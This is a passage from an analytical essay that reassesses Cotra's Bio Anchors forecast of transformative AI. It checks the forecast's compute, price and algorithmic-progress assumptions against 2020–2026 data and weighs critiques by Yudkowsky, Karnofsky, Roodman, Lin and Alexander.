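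Cotra thought these considerations cancelled out near the median, but not across the whole curve. She thought the model's early probabilities were probably too high, because the next few years left little time to discover a cheaper route and bottlenecks could easily cause delays. Its late probabilities were probably too low, because researchers would probably find other routes over many decades. She told a reader of the draft that the chance of transformative AI would reach 10% somewhere between 2031 and 2036, whereas the affordability curve reaches 10% at the beginning of that range.

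### Single rates and the early tail

Cotra gave the training requirement a very wide distribution but used a single number for how quickly prices fall and, for each anchor, a single number for how quickly algorithms improve. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argued that the model was overconfident because these rates should have been distributions that could change over time. He also thought the report put too little weight on short timelines in general. He said he found that his disagreements led to earlier dates only after he had collected them. In December 2023 he added a note that his own median was now 2030 or earlier.

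Cotra had already accepted much of this criticism. When a reader raised it soon after she posted the draft, she agreed that a proper model would include uncertainty about algorithmic progress, and that the uncertainty would be wide. She listed it among the most important topics for further research, along with horizon length and model size. Astral Codex Ten agrees with Hobbhahn and suggests that using distributions would have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis, which might have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input and led to a higher probability of very early AGI.

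The sensitivity analysis would have been useful, but uncertainty about the rates would not by itself have made early dates much more likely. Suppose Cotra had thought the trends equally likely to run four years ahead of her forecast or four years behind it. The probability for 2032 would then be the average of the model's figures for 2036 and 2028, about 18% and 5%. That average is 11.5%, almost the same as the original 11%. The training requirement was already so uncertain that a modest symmetrical error in the rates would barely have changed the probability.

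A faster central estimate would have mattered more. If Cotra had expected the trends to run four years ahead, the probability for 2032 would have risen to 18%. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data, also argued that algorithmic progress would be faster than she had assumed, and later measurements proved him right on that point.

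## How the inputs compare with what happened from 2020 to 2026

Six years of data are now available to check Cotra's assumptions about spending, prices and algorithms. The table gives growth as a yearly multiple, so 1.3 means an increase of 30% a year.

| Input | Bio Anchors report | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 4 times a year, to $1 billion in 2025; then 1.3–1.4 times a year | Investment in the largest cluster of chips grew about 3 times a year |
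| Computation per dollar | 1.3 times a year | About 1.35 times a year |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Roughly 1.1–1.3 times a year |
| Computation in the largest run | 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 | More than 10^26 FLOP in February 2025 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.2–1.4 times a year | About 3 times a year |

The spending forecast was the boldest of these in 2020, and it did well. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI measured investment by the purchase price of the equipment in the largest cluster, which had been tripling every year. By May 2025 companies were building clusters that cost around $10 billion. One cluster serves many training runs, so a single run costs much less. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $400 million training GPT-4.5, which came out in early 2025, while Cotra had forecast $1 billion for that year's largest run. An error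 of two or three times is small compared with the thousandfold increase Cotra had forecast over five years. The first model that Epoch AI put above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

Cotra's price forecast was almost exactly right. Epoch AI treats the length of training runs as a separate factor because a company that runs the same cluster for twice as long gets twice the FLOP. Training computation grew 4.6 times a year, and Epoch AI's estimates for spending and price explain growth of 3.5 to 4 times. The table's figure for run length is only the remainder. But Cotra measured spending by the cost of the computation a run used, so a longer run would have counted as higher spending in her model. By her definition, spending grew about 3.4 times a year (4.6 divided by 1.35), a little slower than she expected.

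Cotra's model has spending growth drop sharply after 2025, and there is little sign of that so far. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing threefold a year. These totals cover everything the companies do with their chips, including serving customers, so they are weak evidence about any single training run. There are also signs that the supply of chips is growing more slowly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Even that is faster than the 1.7 to 1.9 times a year that Cotra's inputs imply for physical computation after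 2025.

Of Cotra's inputs, algorithmic progress was the furthest from what happened. She assumed that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability would halve every two to three and a half years. The usual estimate of the actual rate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) summarises that estimate as a fall of about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, which is a halving roughly every eight months.

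### 3.6 against 10.7, or 2.5 against 12

Two people have combined these rows into a single figure for effective compute, and their numbers differ. Both worked from Takeoff Speeds, a successor to the Bio Anchors model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. It keeps the idea that a developer needs a certain amount of effective compute, and adds a feedback loop in which AI that can do part of AI research speeds up further research and attracts more investment. In 2025 John Crox updated Takeoff Speeds on LessWrong with newer data from Epoch AI. Alexander drew on Crox's work for his February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, and applied the comparison to Cotra's forecast as well.

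| | Forecast (physical × algorithms) | Outcome (physical × algorithms) |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 2.8 × 1.3 = 3.6 | 3.6 × 3.0 = 10.7 |
| Crox | 1.9 × 1.3 = 2.5 | 4 to 5 × 3 = about 12 |

The two agree about algorithms and differ only on physical computation. (Alexander's 3.6 appears twice by coincidence.) Crox took his forecast from the default settings of Davidson's interactive model. Those settings have the world economy growing 3% a year, the share of it spent on computing growing 19% a year, and the share of computing used for AI training growing 55% a year. Together, these rates multiply to a factor of 1.9 a year. Alexander's total for Cotra and Davidson implies about 2.8.

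To measure the outcome, Crox started from the observed growth in training computation, which was 4 to 5 times a year. Alexander multiplied separate estimates of spending, price and run length, and got 3.6 times a year. Crox had noticed that multiplying the separate estimates, 2.6 for spending and 1.35 for hardware, gives only 3.5, which is below the observed trend. This gap is probably the main reason Crox's total is higher than Alexander's.

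The choice affects algorithms' share of the shortfall. Measured in orders of magnitude, that share is about three quarters in Alexander's comparison and about half in Crox's.

Cotra didn't assume a constant rate, so neither forecast figure describes the Bio Anchors report very well. Her inputs have effective compute growing six- or sevenfold a year until 2025 and about 2.5-fold a year after that. If the true rate was 10.7-fold a year, her model was only about one order of magnitude too low by 2025, because her high forecast for physical computation partly offset her low forecast for algorithms. Before 2025, the error on physical computation was therefore an exception to Alexander's claim that the smaller errors all pointed the same way as the large one.

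### What each correction does to the date

The earlier illustration, with a gap of 12 orders of magnitude in 2020, shows roughly how much each error matters. Correcting only algorithmic progress means replacing 1.3 with 3.0 and leaving physical growth at 2.8.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast, as Alexander gives it | 3.6 | 22 |
| Physical computation corrected | 4.7 | 18 |
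| Algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 | 12 |

Correcting the one input moves the forecast date from about 2042 to about 2033, and correcting everything else moves it only one year earlier. This is why Alexander thinks a single bad estimate ruined an otherwise good forecast.

Because Cotra caps spending, faster algorithmic progress moves the date more than faster spending does. The calculation that starts in 2025, with a $1 billion run and the medium-horizon anchor, closes the gap around 2044. If spending triples every year, it reaches 1% of American GDP by about 2030 and can then grow only as fast as the economy. The date stays at about 2044 because spending would have reached the same cap anyway, only later. If spending follows Cotra's forecast but algorithms improve threefold a year, the gap closes around 2035. With both changes, it closes around 2034.

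But a user of Cotra's spreadsheet could not get these results by changing the rate alone, because the model also capped how far algorithms could reduce the requirement over the whole century. The cap was a factor of 100 for the short-horizon anchor and 1,000 for the medium-horizon anchor. At a threefold improvement every year, algorithms would have reached the first cap in 2024 and the second in 2026. So Cotra was too cautious about how far algorithms could improve as well as how fast, unless progress on language models is a poor guide to progress towards a transformative model.

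### The rerun of Davidson's model

Besides comparing growth rates, Crox reran the Takeoff Speeds model. Its milestone is full economic automation, meaning AI that could do any task people were paid for in 2020, at competitive cost and after at most a year of work to integrate it. This is stricter in one way than Cotra's transformative AI, since it covers every task, but it doesn't require the economy to have grown. The original model put full automation at around 2040.

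Crox's main changes were to replace Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's and to lower the amount of effective compute that full automation would need.

He based his estimate of the requirement on what AI could already do. He guessed that the best models of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and that each represented about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, measured in 2022 algorithms. Davidson's central estimate was that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Models at 2.5% would need a little over five more, so full automation would require 2 × 10^32 FLOP, compared with the 10^36 Davidson had used.

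| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox then built three scenarios by hand, two of which slow the growth of computation and algorithms to allow for limits on money and energy. Full automation arrives in 2027 or 2028 in the central scenario, 2026 in the aggressive one and 2035 in the conservative one. The average, about 2030, is the date most people quote.

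Putting Epoch AI's measurements into the model moves the date only to late 2034, although Astral Codex Ten gives the impression that they are enough to produce 2030. The 2030 date also depends on the lower requirement, which has the larger effect of the two changes and is based on the guess of 2.5%. Crox called this change the more debatable one and said the guess was hard to ground in data. His best evidence was a set of tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which late-2024 models scored about as well on research engineering tasks as human experts who worked for about four hours. He warned that the results would shift substantially if the true share were 0.25% or 15%.

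The rerun therefore supports a narrower claim than Alexander's. More accurate growth rates would have moved the forecast of a model like this five or six years earlier. A forecast of 2030 or sooner also requires believing that the compute requirement was several orders of magnitude too high, which can't be established from chip prices or company accounts.

### Why the estimate of algorithmic progress was low

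Cotra's main source, Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, implies that algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year. She assumed slower growth because the study's benchmark was so narrow. If she had used the study's rate, the gap in the illustration would have closed in 18 years instead of 22. Her adjustment explains roughly a third of the error, and the rest came from the source.

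Alexander's explanation is that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the ways to reduce the compute it required. They had far more left to find at the frontier of AI. If he is right, Cotra's reason for the adjustment was backwards, because the narrow benchmark understated the rate she was trying to estimate.

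A related explanation is that some innovations help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a design called mixture of experts makes a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a real case. The Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM in 2017 and 2018, and its advantage grows as models get bigger. Hernandez and Brown held performance at the level of a 2012 network, so they could only measure how innovations affected small training runs. If this explanation is right, forecasters could not use a single correct yearly rate, because the gain from new algorithms would depend on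 how much computation developers were using.

### Newer measurements

The threefold figure covers data only up to 2023, and later estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrive at about sixfold. They first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F in this way:

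C = k × log F + b

Here k measures how much capability increases with extra computation, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Estimating k required models that differed in size but shared the same algorithms and data. Enough information was available for only three families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, and their average k was 0.168. In frontier models, b had been rising by 0.297 a year. Together, these figures imply that the computation needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

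Estimates of algorithmic progress are very uncertain. The first two LLaMA families imply gains of about fivefold and fourfold a year, while LLaMA 3.1 implies 20-fold. Ho and colleagues say they are more suspicious of that last result but had no strong reason to drop it. Their full range is from 1 (no gain) to 50 times a year. Using Alexander's figure of 3.6-fold annual growth in physical computation, a sixfold annual gain in algorithms closes the 12-order gap in nine years, a 50-fold gain closes it in about five, and no gain closes it in 22, as in the original forecast. The size of Cotra's error is therefore unsettled, although most of the range lies well above what she assumed.

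*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, gives an even higher estimate of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. It draws a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least computation up to that point. A reader of the LessWrong version objected that the result depends heavily on LLaMA 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which many people believe used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later models could easily match them with less. Without those two, the reader expected the method to give rates similar to earlier work. The objection seems sound for scoring Cotra's forecast, because she needed to know how quickly the best available algorithms improve, and starting from inefficient models exaggerates that rate.

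In December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before developers train it further, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports him saying that most Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new records. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress. IT之家's Chinese article *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) paraphrases his colleague Sam McCandlish as adding that outsiders generally overestimate how much computation Anthropic uses.

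These disclosures make Cotra's forecast of physical computation look too high, if anything. Her inputs imply that the largest training run in 2026 would use about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. A model trained on 10^26 FLOP would have used about 300 times as much computation as GPT-3. That is growth of about 2.6 times a year over six years, well below Epoch AI's figure of 4.6. If such a model was at the frontier, better algorithms must have contributed more to progress than Epoch AI's figures suggest.

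The estimate by Ho and colleagues would rise too, because it relies on public guesses about training computation. When those guesses are too high for recent models, the method attributes some algorithmic gains to computation. If the guesses were accurate for models from 2022 but five times too high for models from 2025, the sixfold rate would become about tenfold.

One company's figures are limited evidence. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the statement covers only "most" Claude models, so the largest ones may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to McCandlish, so the rest of the industry may have relied more on computation.

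Kaplan's data also show why a single rate is hard to estimate. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, as Radar Digital reports. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, so an estimate based on pretraining alone would miss it. The opposite seems to have happened at OpenAI. METR estimates that pretraining loss there has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, with no matching acceleration in measured capabilities.

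### nostalgebraist's objection

An early critic, the blogger nostalgebraist, had pointed to the weak input, mostly while arguing that Cotra's model was little more than the assumption that Moore's Law would continue indefinitely. Moore's Law is the long-running trend of chips getting more powerful for the same price. If it never stops, nostalgebraist argued, somebody will eventually have enough computation for any method, even one as absurd as simulating all of animal evolution. Alexander replies on Astral Codex Ten that Moore's Law continuing was only one background assumption among many, and that the model was useful because it calculated a date from it. He adds that AGI now seems likely to arrive before the trend breaks down.

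Cotra's own inputs suggest that each of them is right about part of the forecast. Between 2020 and 2050, at her assumed rates, falling prices contribute about 3.6 orders of magnitude, spending more than five and a half, and algorithms up to three for the medium-horizon anchor. Moore's Law supplies less than a third of the total. After 2050, spending and algorithms have nearly reached their caps, so almost all further progress has to come from cheaper chips. The objection therefore applies to the late part of her curve, and to the long-horizon and evolution anchors that depend on it. It is much weaker against the probabilities for 2036 or 2050. Since 2020, cheaper computation has supplied only about an eighth of the growth in effective compute, based on Alexander's total of 10.7 times a year.

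nostalgebraist's other complaint has aged better. Almost as an aside, the same critique noted that the forecast of algorithmic progress came from one paper on image classifiers, and complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. Alexander agrees with what he takes to be the broader point, that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers and that many of Cotra's were rough guesses. That was a good reason to distrust the estimate, but it gave readers no way to tell whether the true rate was faster or slower, and Cotra had already decided that slower was more likely.

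## Whether biological anchors carry any information

Correcting Cotra's growth rates changes how quickly developers approach the training requirement, but it doesn't show whether the requirement itself was sensible. In December 2021, Yudkowsky argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that no requirement derived from biology could be sensible. The essay is a dialogue in which Yudkowsky debates forecasters from 1988 onwards, the last of whom is an imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy.

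### Yudkowsky's argument

On his account, the date of AGI depends on how much computation is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computation they would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first on a graph but know almost nothing about the other two. He illustrates the problem with a joke law that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world will end without knowing the IQ needed today. Guessing that IQ in five different ways and averaging the guesses wouldn't help.

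Yudkowsky thinks biology cannot fill the gap, because brains and AI systems use computation too differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know roughly how brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how either turns computation into thought, and he thinks that if they knew more, comparing the two by computation would look just as silly. One difference he sees is that neurons are slow, so a brain recognising a face can perform only about 100 steps in sequence and compensates by doing a vast number of things at once. A chip performs billions of steps in sequence every second. A fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not generally true, so he is confident that a good enough engineer could build a mind that used less computation than a brain, though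 he doesn't claim to know when anyone will be good enough.

He then turns to earlier attempts. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a brain performs 10^13 operations per second, predicted a supercomputer of that speed by 2010, and expected human-level AI at about the same time. The supercomputer arrived in 2008, without the AI. Around 2006 somebody online added up the computation of all animal brains in history, got a total of about 10^43, and concluded that AGI was nowhere near. Yudkowsky sees Cotra's report as the next in this series, correcting its predecessor's choice of biological quantity while keeping the underlying mistake. He also cites Platt's law, the writer Charles Platt's observation that people always forecast strong AI for thirty years ahead, which in 2020 meant 2050. (Yudkowsky admits that he had made a bad forecast of his own in 1999, when he thought a self-improving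 AI would most likely take off by 2020.)

His last premise is that researchers look for the easiest route to their goal, so they will find one that makes the estimate irrelevant. Cotra's model already allows for better methods by halving the computation requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky replies that this rate doesn't fit the past. It implies that algorithms became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so the techniques of 2006, with 50 times the computation, should have matched any system of 2021. But in 2006 researchers could barely train a network more than a few layers deep, and extra computation would have helped them very little. In 2007 the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models, because nobody had a standard way to get better results from a single larger one.

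This argument is the best in the essay, and it does not depend on anything about brains. It pointed to the input that later proved most wrong.

Yudkowsky first concludes from these premises that Cotra's median is predictably too late. The imaginary spokesman objects that Yudkowsky also doubts the existing approach would work at all, and guesses that a GPT-style model scaled up to brain size would level off at about the ability he expected of GPT-4. If so, the true requirement might be higher than Cotra's estimate, and nobody could predict the direction of her error. Yudkowsky grants that the objection has "some justice". He then concludes that the biological estimate is very little evidence of when AGI will arrive, which is a reason to ignore Cotra's median of 2050. Separately, his own view of AI leads him to expect AGI sooner than she did.

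### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, had already agreed with much of this. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI by training one enormous model through blind trial and error. He expected narrow systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually become broader. But he thought that once developers could afford the crude method, somebody would probably either use it or have already found a cheaper one. He therefore treated the forecast's dates as a soft upper bound and used them to decide which probabilities he could take seriously.

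| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

Later that December, Karnofsky answered Yudkowsky in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He wrote that most of Yudkowsky's essay attacks an assumption that Cotra never made. She had discussed the possibility that transformative AI would come from a different paradigm, and argued that her median would still be useful because a paradigm that needed less compute could only bring the date forward.

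He answers the 20-watt analogy by saying he would take a forecast based on power seriously if power behaved as computation does. AI performance would have to improve reliably with power use, machines with an insect's power budget would have to show roughly insect-like abilities, and no better measure could be available. Computation meets these conditions fairly well, which makes the comparison with brains a rough empirical regularity instead of an arbitrary coincidence of units. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) describes a related argument, made by the researcher Carl Shulman and others, that people find the best algorithms for a given amount of computation soon after they can afford that much. If so, even paradigm changes roughly follow the supply of computation.

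Karnofsky also defends the earlier forecasts. He finds Moravec's prediction impressive given the common belief in 1988 that human-level AI was nowhere in sight. If transformative AI arrives around 2030, Moravec's 2010 forecast will have been twenty years too early and Cotra's 2050 forecast twenty years too late, which would count against the view that biological forecasts err in a predictable way. On Platt's law, Karnofsky says a trend line through past forecasts would put AI more than 30 years away. A commenter who fitted the line confirmed this but found that the law didn't look too bad after dropping every forecast later than 2100, so the law is weak evidence either way.

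Yudkowsky's essay is a weaker objection to treating the anchors as a soft upper bound than to Cotra's median. If a cheaper method produces transformative AI in 2032, the bound will have held even though her median was too late. A soft upper bound gives no reason to think that AI will take a long time, and Karnofsky concedes that someone who expects it soon for other reasons need not change their mind. Yet he also found it hard to sympathise with a probability above 50% for transformative AI by 2036, partly because of the anchors. If long-horizon tasks turned out to be important, he could hardly imagine developers being able to afford the necessary training runs by then. That argument treats the anchors as more than an upper bound, because it assumes that nobody will find a cheaper method, and he saw no particular reason to expect a different paradigm within 15 years. Cotra also treated her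 figures as more than a bound, offering them as a "rough central estimate".

Yudkowsky had a similar dispute with people who treated the report as a neutral default. They told him that, since he might be wrong, he should move his forecast some way towards 2050. He replied that a forecast with a median 50,000 years away would be even vaguer, but would imply about a 99% chance of no AGI in the next thousand years, which nobody would call modest. General doubt about a forecast is no reason to move it later.

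### Averaging incompatible anchors

The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft of the report in April 2020 and objected to the way Cotra combined the anchors. He pointed out that they contradict one another and that she averaged them even though they were all supposed to measure the same thing. The usual way to combine independent measurements of one quantity is to multiply their probability distributions, which favours values that all of them allow.

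Averaging the distributions and multiplying them give very different results. Suppose the estimated requirement is 10^31 FLOP under one anchor and 10^38 under another, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. Averaging leaves two humps, with half the probability around each value. Multiplying gives a single hump at about 10^34.5, a value that was relatively unlikely under both anchors, with a standard deviation of only 1.4 orders of magnitude. Roodman wanted Cotra to ask what could reconcile the anchors, and didn't insist on applying the formula mechanically. He suggested a single model with two levels of training. At one level, a network learns, as an animal does in its lifetime, and at the other, researchers search for better designs, as evolution did.

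Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that the anchors are rival hypotheses about what the first transformative model will be like, and this seems right for the horizon anchors. If training needs either short or long horizons, and nobody knows which, multiplying the two distributions would give high confidence in a middle value that neither hypothesis supports.

Cotra presented the evolution anchor, an estimate of evolution's total computation, as a soft upper limit on what people would need, but then used it as the centre of a distribution. An upper limit doesn't belong in an average of central estimates. Dropping the anchor and scaling up the other weights would move the model's median only slightly, from 2052 to about 2050.

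### Whether evolution gives an upper bound

Jennifer Lin, who reviewed the report in April 2022, questioned the bound itself. She argued that to rerun evolution on a computer, developers would need, in addition to neurons, an environment complex enough to reward intelligence, simulated bodies to connect brains to it, and a set of possible brain designs to search through. She thought existing simulation technology could supply the environment, though this might account for a substantial share of the total cost. She was more worried about the designs. Brains have intricate feedback connections and rewire themselves over a lifetime, and nobody knows how to define a space of designs that includes something like a brain but is small enough to search.

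Ahuja and Schmidt collected several estimates of what such a rerun would cost:

| What the calculation counts | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Neurons only, as in Cotra's anchor | 10^41 |
| Neurons and a simple simulated world | Still about 10^41 |
| All the computation that the Earth's energy supply could have supported | 10^45 |
| Every atom in every organism | 10^60 |

The blogger Nuño Sempere estimated the computation needed for the simple world from the computer game Minecraft and a model of the atmosphere. Running either for a billion simulated years adds less than 10^30 FLOP, which is negligible. The researcher Ege Erdil made the energy estimate by starting from the physical minimum for processing a bit of information and adjusting for the inefficiency of real systems. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced that minimum with the efficiency of actual brains and bodies, which lowered the figure to between 2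 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40. They warn that even this is not a safe limit, because simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself. Evolution on Earth may also have been extremely lucky. Any intelligent observer must live somewhere that evolution succeeded, however rarely it does, and Erdil thought allowing for this might raise the estimate by up to six orders of magnitude.

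So the evolution anchor is an upper bound only if developers can skip most of the physical detail and know what kind of design to look for. Lin was unsure that they know this. One commenter attributed the dispute to different starting assumptions. Lin gave about a 50% chance that the brain has some essential feature that researchers could not find even with as much computation as evolution used, while Cotra gave 10% and the commenter gave 5%. Lin accepted this description. To support her doubts, she cited results on simple feedforward networks, which can learn to add numbers of a given length but then fail on longer ones. She agreed that she had not shown the same for other architectures.

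Lin and Yudkowsky both doubted that the architectures of the time would scale to transformative AI, but they drew opposite conclusions about dates. Yudkowsky expected researchers to find a better method before the 2050s, while Lin could imagine the necessary breakthroughs taking much longer than 30 years. AI built on descendants of the same methods has progressed so fast since 2022 that her 50% now looks too high. Progress could still stall before transformative AI, but only at a late stage.

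### Do the extreme anchors cancel?

In 2026 Alexander partially defended the anchors on Astral Codex Ten. He argued that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so the average is close to the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. Using only that anchor would give almost the same date as using all of them. He admitted that he couldn't tell whether this was good method or good luck.

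Cotra's weights support him on the median. The anchors below the medium-horizon one have a combined weight of 35%, and so do the anchors above it plus the possibility that no anchor is enough. But Cotra chose these weights by judgement, so their balance isn't evidence that the middle value is correct. It also doesn't support the probability of an early date, which came mostly from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors and mattered more to a funder in 2020 than the median did.

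A LessWrong author who replied to Alexander that year compared the report to an economist's growth forecast. The economist expects growth of about 2.5%, with a 10% chance that the Second Coming ends all economic activity and a 10% chance that friendly aliens multiply output by 100,000. The two extremes cancel out, but a prime minister who saw them would stop trusting the 2.5%. The LessWrong author thinks readers should likewise have stopped trusting the report's forecast when they saw an anchor made up mostly of nematodes' computation.

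The comparison is unfair to the evolution anchor, which makes some sense as a limit, but the point about cancelling errors is sound. Rough estimates work when their errors are small. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, their product is typically off by a factor of about five. If each is wrong by a factor of 100, the product is typically off by a factor of about 30,000. Cotra's estimate of model size alone was uncertain by a factor of around 1,000 either way.

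The choice of horizon also matters more than Alexander claims. He says it hardly matters over a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, but by his own figures the medians for the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart. Effective compute would take almost 13 years to cover that distance at his forecast growth rate of 3.6 times a year, and almost seven at the observed rate of 10.7. Faster growth shortens this delay, so the error in forecasting algorithmic progress has made the dispute over anchors less important than it was in 2020.

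### Run-time reasoning as a new paradigm

Yudkowsky's argument relied heavily on the prospect of a new method, and Alexander says that none had arrived by early 2026. He finds that models kept improving roughly as predicted by the scaling laws, which relate performance to computation. The one break in the trend came around 2024, when developers began training models to reason at run time. Such a model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, so its performance depends on the computation used to answer as well as the computation used in training. Alexander considers this interesting but too small to count as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind.

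The LessWrong author disagrees and says run-time reasoning is exactly what Yudkowsky was talking about. Each earlier GPT generation used about 100 times the training computation of the one before, while GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times that of GPT-4. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from something Cotra's model did not measure. A commenter on the reply partly defended Cotra, estimating that run-time reasoning had delivered about two years of progress almost free, a one-off gain, modest compared with the many orders of magnitude that came from larger training runs.

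Whether run-time reasoning counts as the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind depends on which of his standards one applies. At one point he says that even a small shift would invalidate Cotra's calculation if it cut costs by more than half in two years. Run-time reasoning easily meets this very low standard. But so does ordinary algorithmic progress, usually estimated at a threefold improvement every year, which makes the paradigm objection the same as the complaint about Cotra's algorithmic input. Elsewhere he predicts a more radical change, to a system so unlike a trained network that parameters and training examples might not describe it. That has not happened. Reasoning models are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent, and they build on the pretraining that Cotra described. Mixture of experts, which Yudkowsky named as a possible next step while doubting that it would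 succeed, has since become common, but he had classed it as part of deep learning.

His guess that GPT-style models would level off near GPT-4 is harder to judge. Models have far surpassed GPT-4, but developers changed the training as well as the scale, and nobody has trained the brain-sized model he described. Successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical pretraining loss but rising scores, which suggests that much of the recent improvement came from the later stages of training.

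Alexander credits Yudkowsky with a broader argument, that AI would arrive before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers replaced it. Yudkowsky's essay does contain this argument, since it allows that deep learning might still be the leading method if AI arrived before 2030. This was good reasoning about the direction of Cotra's error, and it used no biology. But most of the essay is about deep learning being replaced, and so far deep learning has succeeded quickly instead.

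### What METR time horizons measure

Alexander tests the horizon anchors against measurements by METR. The organisation times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt them. It fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β controls how steeply the success rate falls as t increases, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of one hour completes a fifth of the tasks that take a person four hours.

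According to Astral Codex Ten, models' horizons had reached hours by February 2026 and were approaching a day. Alexander rules out the "seconds" anchor because models passed that point without becoming AGI. He also doubts that AGI requires a horizon of years, because people can divide most long projects into shorter parts. The AI Futures team, a forecasting group, guessed that serious self-improvement would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months. Alexander says that if they are right, all three anchors were off by at least an order of magnitude.

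This inference confuses METR's measure with Cotra's effective horizon length. METR measures how long a task a finished model can complete. Effective horizon length is how much experience a model must process during training before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped. A model trained entirely to predict the next word has an effective horizon of about a second, however long the tasks it can do. Models trained mostly on short-horizon feedback can handle hours of work, which is evidence for the short-horizon anchor, the opposite of what Alexander concluded.

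METR's results can still count as indirect evidence against long horizons. The case for long horizons was that models would need feedback on extended work to learn it, which would take enormous amounts of compute. In software, at least, models have learned a lot of extended work with far less. Reinforcement learning on whole tasks does lengthen the effective horizon, since the reward may come only after thousands of words of reasoning. But if 1% of the training data had a horizon of one hour and the rest one second, the average would be 37 seconds, well within the short-horizon range. Software is unusually favourable, however, because a computer can check much of the work. Running a company or a research programme might need the slow feedback that Cotra worried about.

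### The requirement itself

Transformative AI has not yet been built, but that rules out only the lowest estimates of the compute it requires. At the rate of growth Alexander observed, the largest training runs of 2026 are equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is above the lifetime anchor's median but only a hundredth of the short-horizon anchor's median. Cotra's distribution put less than 10% of its probability below 10^29 FLOP.

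Even the arrival of transformative AI would not settle which anchor was closest. If a developer trained the first transformative model in 2028 using 10^28 FLOP, that would show the amount was enough, but a better-designed run might have needed far less. Comparing the figure with Cotra's estimates would also require working out how much compute the same run would have needed with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms had improved threefold a year, it would have needed about 7 × 10^31 FLOP, fairly close to the short-horizon median. If they had improved sixfold a year, it would have needed about 2 × 10^34, almost exactly the medium-horizon median.

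## How and why Cotra shortened the forecast

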